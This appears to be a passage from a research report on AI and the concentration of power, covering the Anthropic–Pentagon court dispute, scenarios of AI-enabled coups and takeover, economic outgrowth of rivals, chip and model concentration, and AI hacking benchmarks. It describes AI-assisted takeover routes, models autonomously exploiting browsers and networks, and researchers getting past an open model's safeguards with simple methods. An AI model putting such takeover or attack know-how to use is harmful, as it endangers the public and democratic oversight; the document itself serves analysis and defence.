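| Law on supply chains | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot reach, change or shut down a model already in use | It shapes the behaviour of each new version through training |
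| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

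The dispute between Anthropic and the US government showed that a government can hurt a leading AI company within days. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But the pressure did not make the company accept the contract term, and the government could not easily do without the company. In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A company with a larger lead would be even harder to cut off.

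Anthropic also argued its case in emails, interviews and court filings. It was trying to limit how the government used its product, not to take over the government. A company hiding its best systems would give officials much less to react to. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government can punish a company whose actions it can see, but weak evidence that it would notice a secret takeover attempt in time to stop it.

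The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more relevant to takeovers that involve a head of government. Forethought had recommended that developers write limits into their government contracts, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon didn't need to change Anthropic's terms, because it could look for another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the government broke with Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

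The courts restrained the government more effectively than the contract did. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures in the spring, and the government complied for more than five months. But courts were not always willing to intervene. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit cited an active military conflict in April when it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Forethought also expects armies to deploy AI with the fewest safeguards during a crisis.

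The Pentagon's case rested partly on a fear of hidden loyalties. Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries, warned in a memorandum that Claude was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If that is right, the same concern applies to any model that replaces Claude.

### Rivals, resistance and unreliable machines

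The main reason to doubt Forethought's scenarios is that the leader in AI may have rivals close behind. If several companies and agencies have similar systems, one can audit another's models, defend against its hacking and warn the public. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, and recommends measures such as buying military AI from several suppliers. But rivals can stop a coup only if they have some power inside the country. If the president's robots had surrounded the US Congress, a Chinese company with equally good models could do little to help. American companies could do more if they sold systems to the same army or were willing to expose the plot.

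People might also refuse to take part. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely suffer even a failed coup. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so, in Singh's terms, everyone expects a coup to fail. Technical staff can also resist. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' competitor. They acted in a personal capacity and could not force anyone to change a contract, but an AI company cannot entirely ignore engineers it needs.

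People are best able to resist while the machines still depend on them. If a leader needs a general's help to automate the army, the general has a selfish reason to hesitate, because the leader may have no use for generals afterwards. The leader can promise to keep the general on, but nobody could enforce that promise once the robots were in place. Forethought similarly argues that after a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI, and that strikes would matter less if machines did the strikers' jobs. Refusal would therefore have to come early, when the danger still looks speculative.

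The machines might also fail. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the judges who ruled against the company also had doubts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable". A plotter usually gets one attempt, and a robot battalion that stops at a roadblock or fires on the plotter's own side could end it. In the example of the ten battalions, the human commanders join only because they are certain that the machines will act. If they think the machines might fail, they again have to guess whether enough battalions will act.

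The unreliability of AI protects a country mainly against coups that need robots to fight, and only until the systems improve. A leader can use imperfect AI for surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution, because human staff can correct its mistakes and a single error will rarely make the whole effort fail. A gradual takeover could therefore become possible well before robots are capable of seizing a capital.

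### How widely available tools could help a few people seize power

Even without exclusive access to an AI system, plotters could use hacking tools that anyone can buy or download to stage a coup with fewer people. They used to need technicians in several places to cut off a ministry's telephones, jam an army's orders and put a false announcement on television, and any of those technicians could refuse or inform on them. If an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in these systems by itself, a few officers with one or two battalions might be able to do all three. They could win without defeating the rest of the army, by keeping it confused until the outcome seemed settled.

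The spread of AI tools to many people could help to concentrate power. Thousands of groups could have the same tools, and one well-placed group could use them to capture a state that already has an army, a treasury and a secret police. A group's position within the state matters more here than having the tools. A criminal gang with the same software could black out the capital, but it would have no troops to send to the palace and no officers who might obey it.

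Defenders can sometimes get such tools first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which deploys its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it briefed government officials before making the model available outside the company. A head start lets defenders repair weaknesses before similar tools become common. But it also lets a private company choose who gets protected first, and the company may leave out an electoral commission or an opposition party.

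A junta that used cheap software to take power by cutting off the army's communications for six hours would then govern a country where other officers could buy the same software. It would have a strong motive to restrict the software, monitor everyone who might use it and replace its remaining officers with machines.

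## Could one country or company outgrow all its rivals?

Whoever takes over a state still shares the world with other states. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage is relative, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy everyone else may not be enough either, because a ruler of the world also has to withstand attacks.

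From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and people still disagree about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader argued that it could have bombed Soviet cities and kept building bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States did not try to dominate the world this way. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that people avoid betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but that an AI system might not.

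Tom Davidson's post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores how a country that leads in AI might, without war, grow so much faster than the others that it ends up producing nearly everything. Davidson calls the post speculative and sets military questions aside.

### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. If American output is eight times British output today, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

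Davidson expects growth to accelerate once machines can do both mental and physical work. A country that doubles its output today can't double its workforce the following year. With capable enough robots and AI, it could do so by spending the extra output on more machines, which would produce still more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much.

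A pair of equations shows what acceleration would do to a lead. Y is a country's output, dY/dt is how much it adds per year, and k is a constant:

Exponential growth: dY/dt = k × Y

Accelerating growth: dY/dt = k × Y²

Under the second equation, an economy that is twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Its growth is easiest to calculate using 1/Y, which falls by a constant k every year.

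Suppose a leader starts with an output of 1 and a follower with 0.8, and k is 0.04, so the leader initially grows by 4 percent a year. The leader's 1/Y starts at 1 and the follower's at 1.25. When the leader's output reaches 10, both values of 1/Y have fallen by 0.9, the leader's to 0.1 and the follower's to 0.35. The follower's output is then about 2.9.

| Years passed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
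|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 56 percent |
| 22.5 | 10 | 2.9 | 78 percent |
| 24.75 | 100 | 3.8 | 96 percent |

By the last row of the table, the follower's share has collapsed even though it is growing by about 15 percent a year, faster than almost any country in history. The equation is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that output would grow in proportion to its own square, and the equation would make the leader's output infinite in year 25.

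The follower in this example is always six and a quarter years behind the leader. It reaches an output of 10 in year 28.75 and 100 in year 31. The gap in output still becomes much larger, because growth keeps speeding up.

### When the acceleration ends

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth proportional to the square of size becomes infinite by a particular date because the equation treats growth as continuous. The paper is about AI systems that help build better AI systems, but it uses the same kind of equation. Real improvement comes in steps, because a new model has to be finished before it can help design the next one. If every step takes at least some minimum time, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks the acceleration would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the steps. Growth could then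 plausibly continue as a very fast exponential before reaching a plateau.

If two rivals followed the same growth path but one started earlier, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's would rise while growth accelerated, stay constant while both grew at the same exponential rate, and fall once the leader's growth levelled off. The size of the ratio would depend on how many times an economy could double in the length of the head start. With a six-month head start and output that doubles once a year, the leader's economy would be about 1.4 times the size of the follower's. If output doubled every month, it would be 64 times as large.

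Most published estimates for physical production are near the slower figure. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also estimates a doubling time of about a year for robot factories that use current physical technology. It forecasts that, before then, AI systems directing human workers would raise output tenfold within a few years. Davidson thinks doubling times could plausibly fall to weeks as technology approaches its limits. But a leader would need to keep its head start until then.

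AI research could speed up sooner than factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that AI progress might become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stay at their estimated level and nothing else gets in the way. It warns that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Full automation is also a demanding condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that growth slows again if some essential tasks still need people, because they become the limiting factor.

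The country that builds the best AI may not be the one that grows fastest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions favoured the great power that spread a technology through its whole economy, whether or not that power had pioneered it. Those who expect rapid change reply that this history would be a poor guide if AI could remove the obstacles to its own use. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the one to build robots and factories.

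### Trade, and the need for half the world

Countries that trade with one another grow partly as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone while everyone had the same technology, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

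Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow all its rivals. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now one to three, by eight, since multiplying the American share of a quarter by eight would give twice the world's output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

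No country is self-sufficient. Different countries carry out different steps in making advanced chips, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. It could also get better terms by threatening to stop trading, or withdraw gradually. With output doubling every year or faster, it might soon recover what it lost.

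Members of a dominant bloc would also have reason to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might never cut off the 49. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away.

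### Can the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed. AI developers also copy each other. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing time made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

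Ordinary commerce would spread the technology even without theft. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by advising, for example, German manufacturers. German factories would then make robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer.

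For this reason, Forethought argues that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, since it could overrule the companies that wanted to sell.

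Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that AI secrets would be easier to keep than industrial secrets were. Research might run ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, but people would leak and spy at about the usual speed. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. England failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak much less than an entire economy.

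Kokotajlo later concluded that this argument was wrong. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares rival projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If the leading project makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, then faster public research speeds up both projects, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing perhaps 30 percent of the important research might get far enough ahead.

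The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether copying would speed up along with research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader each month by copying. In a simplified version, the leader's research adds two points a month more than the follower's, and copying closes a tenth of the gap. The gap settles at 20 points, because copying then gains the follower two points a month, which offsets the leader's faster research. If research on both sides became ten times faster, the gap would settle at 200 points, unless copying also became ten times faster, in which case it would stay at 20.

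Rivals may find it harder to copy the leader's technology through spying and leaks once AI systems replace its human staff. A foreign agency would then have no employees to bribe and no jobs in which to place an agent. Better AI would also help the leader keep hackers out. Rivals could still steal the technology before then, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model.

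A leader can protect its technology from spies more easily than from customers. Rivals can study any product it sells, and a rival whose own AI is only slightly worse could do so quickly. If the rival has only human engineers, the product may be obsolete before they understand it. Refusing to sell anything would prevent this, but the leader would also lose the income and foreign factories that make fast growth easier.

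### Resources in space

Even a leader that succeeded would eventually reach the limits of technology, and its rivals would then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could use its temporary lead to take resources that nobody can copy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest might increase its output by a factor of a billion if it had enough raw materials. Matching its technology later would then not help its rivals much.

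Whether space could make a country dominant in the first place is less clear. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to take only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if others saw what was at stake and launched their own missions. To take nearly all of them, it would need a large advantage from arriving first. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever begins a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Other comments on the post mention the difficulty of sending power across planetary distances and the damage from radiation. One suggests that Earth has so much room for growth that the contest could be over before anyone needs to leave.

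The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but states still disagree about who may own resources extracted there. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call for work on property claims in space to start early, before anyone has a lead to protect.

### A large economy and a nuclear-armed neighbour

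A huge economy may not be enough to dominate rivals. American output is about fifteen times Russia's and a thousand times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. To dominate nuclear-armed rivals, the leader would have to use its wealth to develop some way of disarming them.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the dispute over whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that it could track submarines and mobile launchers or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Rivals might also attack before the leader gained such capabilities, although Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over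 seemingly harmless activity. Outgrowing rivals appeals as a strategy partly because it looks harmless for a long time.

### Could a company do it alone?

A company can withhold sales that would help its rivals more easily than a country can, because it decides as a single actor while a government has to restrain many competing firms. In almost every other respect, a company starts much further behind than a country.

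Forethought imagines a company that gains a monopoly on frontier AI and has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor catches up. Even if it managed to buy $1 trillion of machines and factories, the rest of the world would have about $400 trillion. The company would need nine doublings to pass that, reaching $512 trillion, so with nine months of monopoly left, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimates that each doubling would take roughly a year soon after AI matches human workers. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take more than eight years. Davidson later judged success somewhat more likely, because a company might keep its monopoly until its AI had become far better than human workers, but still considers it unlikely.

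The company would also need suppliers such as ASML, which could hold out for a large share of the profits or wait and deal with the second AI company instead. Its factories would also be on some government's territory. In the 2014 discussion with KatjaGrace, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. His main exception was a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent before any government reacted.

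## How concentrated are AI chips and models, and how fast do weaker actors catch up?

A country or company that tried to outgrow its rivals would have to stay ahead of them in both chips and models. Chips are expensive and very hard to make, and large numbers of them fill buildings, so researchers can estimate who owns them. Models are files, and someone who gets access to them can copy them in hours.

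The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI compares different chips by converting their top speeds into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The data miss some owners, and chips with the same top speed can perform differently on the same job. Stead and Hobbs's figure of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone is probably too high. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta owned roughly 10 percent, which leaves about 61 percent for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

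Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The five big owners of compute are also all American, so the US government has legal authority over both the companies and most of the data centers.

### Chokepoints further up the supply chain

The chips come from a much smaller group of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares stages of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. Four suppliers with 25 percent each score 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US agencies treat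 a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Index | Equal-sized suppliers that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Close to 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

The gallium score is for countries and the others are for companies. AI development is the least concentrated stage in the table, although competition among developers gets most of the public attention.

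TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips and does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. A blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan could therefore cut off new chips to almost every AI company. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. A supplier there can do more harm by refusing to sell than by raising its price. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a product's cost, tripling the price of gallium raises that cost by only 0.2 percent, but a factory that can't get any gallium can't make the product at all.

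Governments exploit chokepoints through export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023. A country that loses access to new chips keeps its old ones, but its share of the world's AI compute falls as others buy more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A country that began the year with 10 percent of it and bought nothing would have ended it with about 3 percent.

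Controls also give the target a reason to build its own suppliers, which is easier at some stages than at others. Gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, so Akimitsu concludes that China dominates production because of its processing plants, which other countries could also build. Copying ASML's machines is much harder. For now, no country controls every stage. The United States has most of the chips but depends on Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies to make new ones, and on China for minerals.

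Electricity is less concentrated, since every country generates some, but grids are slow to connect large new customers. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes. A company that needs this much power cannot hide its demand, and it depends on the government and utilities wherever it builds.

### Owning chips and using them

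The companies that build the best models don't necessarily own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
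| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If 16 million were running, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the five developers used about 38 percent of them. If new chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, only 12 million may have been running, in which case the five used about half. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

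OpenAI and Anthropic may come to hold a larger share of the world's compute, since they have been adding it faster than the rest of the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. The companies would need enormous revenues to sustain that growth.

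Renting data centres lets a developer grow quickly but gives the owner some power over the developer. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an entire data centre and part of another. The owner, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and builds competing models. An owner that competes with its tenant could refuse to renew the lease, although it would lose the rent.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

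The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long a weak actor has to wait for the same abilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag from scores on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, the lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the developer published the open model's weights.

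The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Big open releases have been roughly two to six months behind for years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The lag has not narrowed steadily across these examples.

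Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what the test measures. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging every model on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. The best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. Since closed models have doubled their task length every 5.5 months, open models are about 4.4 months behind on this measure.

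The lag appears to be somewhat longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that leading open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly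 seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025, so they seemed to be catching up. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI could not tell from its July result how quickly open models would match them. The October figure comes from a different index, so comparing it with AISI's doesn't show whether the lag has grown.

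All these lags are also measured against models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that a laboratory may have reached the same scores earlier with a private model. A rebel group may therefore be further behind a developer's own staff than behind its customers.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Trailing developers may keep up partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it.

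In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

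One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

If the official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by withholding their best models or by blocking customers who send suspiciously many tasks. A company that relied only on distillation would also struggle to overtake its rivals. If distillation is a minor factor, withholding models would cost the American companies a lot of revenue and slow their competitors only a little.

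### Browser attacks for about $1,000

Hacking is a good test of whether copied models give weak actors new abilities, because researchers can measure success, and armed groups and criminals have obvious uses for it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the results of Epoch AI's hacking test with GLM-5.3.

The experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The researchers acted as an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources and worked offline to avoid putting users at risk. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours to build an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. To succeed, GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that could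 read a file on the computer of anyone who opened the page.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model refused no requests, and none of the companies that provided it to the researchers stopped them, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

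The $1,000 leaves out the cost of preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic test environment. It also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser, without success. Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on an additional flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so repeating these attacks might be harder now.

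A small criminal group might struggle to pay $100,000 before its first success. But the preparation mostly produces software and know-how, which one group could sell to many others. Something similar is already happening with simpler attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are combining ready-made hacking software, designed for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

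Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. So far, cheap models seem to have made familiar attacks faster and more common, and to have mostly harmed organisations that neglect basic security.

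### A hardened network and a closed model

The strongest hacking results come from closed models. In December 2026 AISI published tests in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building and securing. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no way in deliberately left for models to find (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

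Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical". OpenAI gives this rating to models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

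The attack was easier than a real one because a setup error gave the models a head start and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with such attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions against concluding that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

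Switching off the safeguards makes the test a poor guide to what ordinary customers can do. It is a better guide to what OpenAI could do, or a government to which it gave unrestricted access, and to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. At $168 for a typical success, the price would stop almost nobody, but OpenAI keeps most people out by controlling who can use the model and for what.

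That protection may not last long. If an open-weight model matched GPT-6.2 Astra after the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, it would arrive between March and June 2027, though this extrapolates from weaker models. But in September, Anthropic researchers concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 was already good at building complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple methods 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in such findings, but US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

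### What defenders gain

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations before attackers had anything similar, and those organisations found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. These included 271 in an early build of Firefox, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. A small software project that Anthropic didn't invite can use those models without needing anyone's permission.

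Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. He also warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

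Finding a flaw helps defenders only if the fix reaches users in time. A burst of published fixes can help attackers for a few days, since each one may reveal a flaw in computers that haven't been updated. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to distribute them, and then release them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when a model can build an attack in less than two days.

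Attackers can also take more risks with AI. They lose little if an agent crashes somebody else's server, while a hospital can't let an agent experiment with the system that holds its patients' records. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates at the time, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The rise that the NCSC reported two months later fits Chismon's prediction, but doesn't show which side will gain more over several years.

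### The same model with a hundred times the compute

A cartel and an interior ministry might download the same model, but if the ministry has a hundred times the compute, it can run 5,000 agents while the cartel runs 50. The cartel can use its agents to go through the accounts of a few customs officers and look for somebody to bribe, while the ministry can watch every customs officer in the country and still have thousands of agents left to search for the cartel.

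How much the extra agents help depends on the task. Suppose each agent has a fixed chance p of breaking into a target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance for each agent | With 10 agents | With 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 18 percent | Almost 100 percent |
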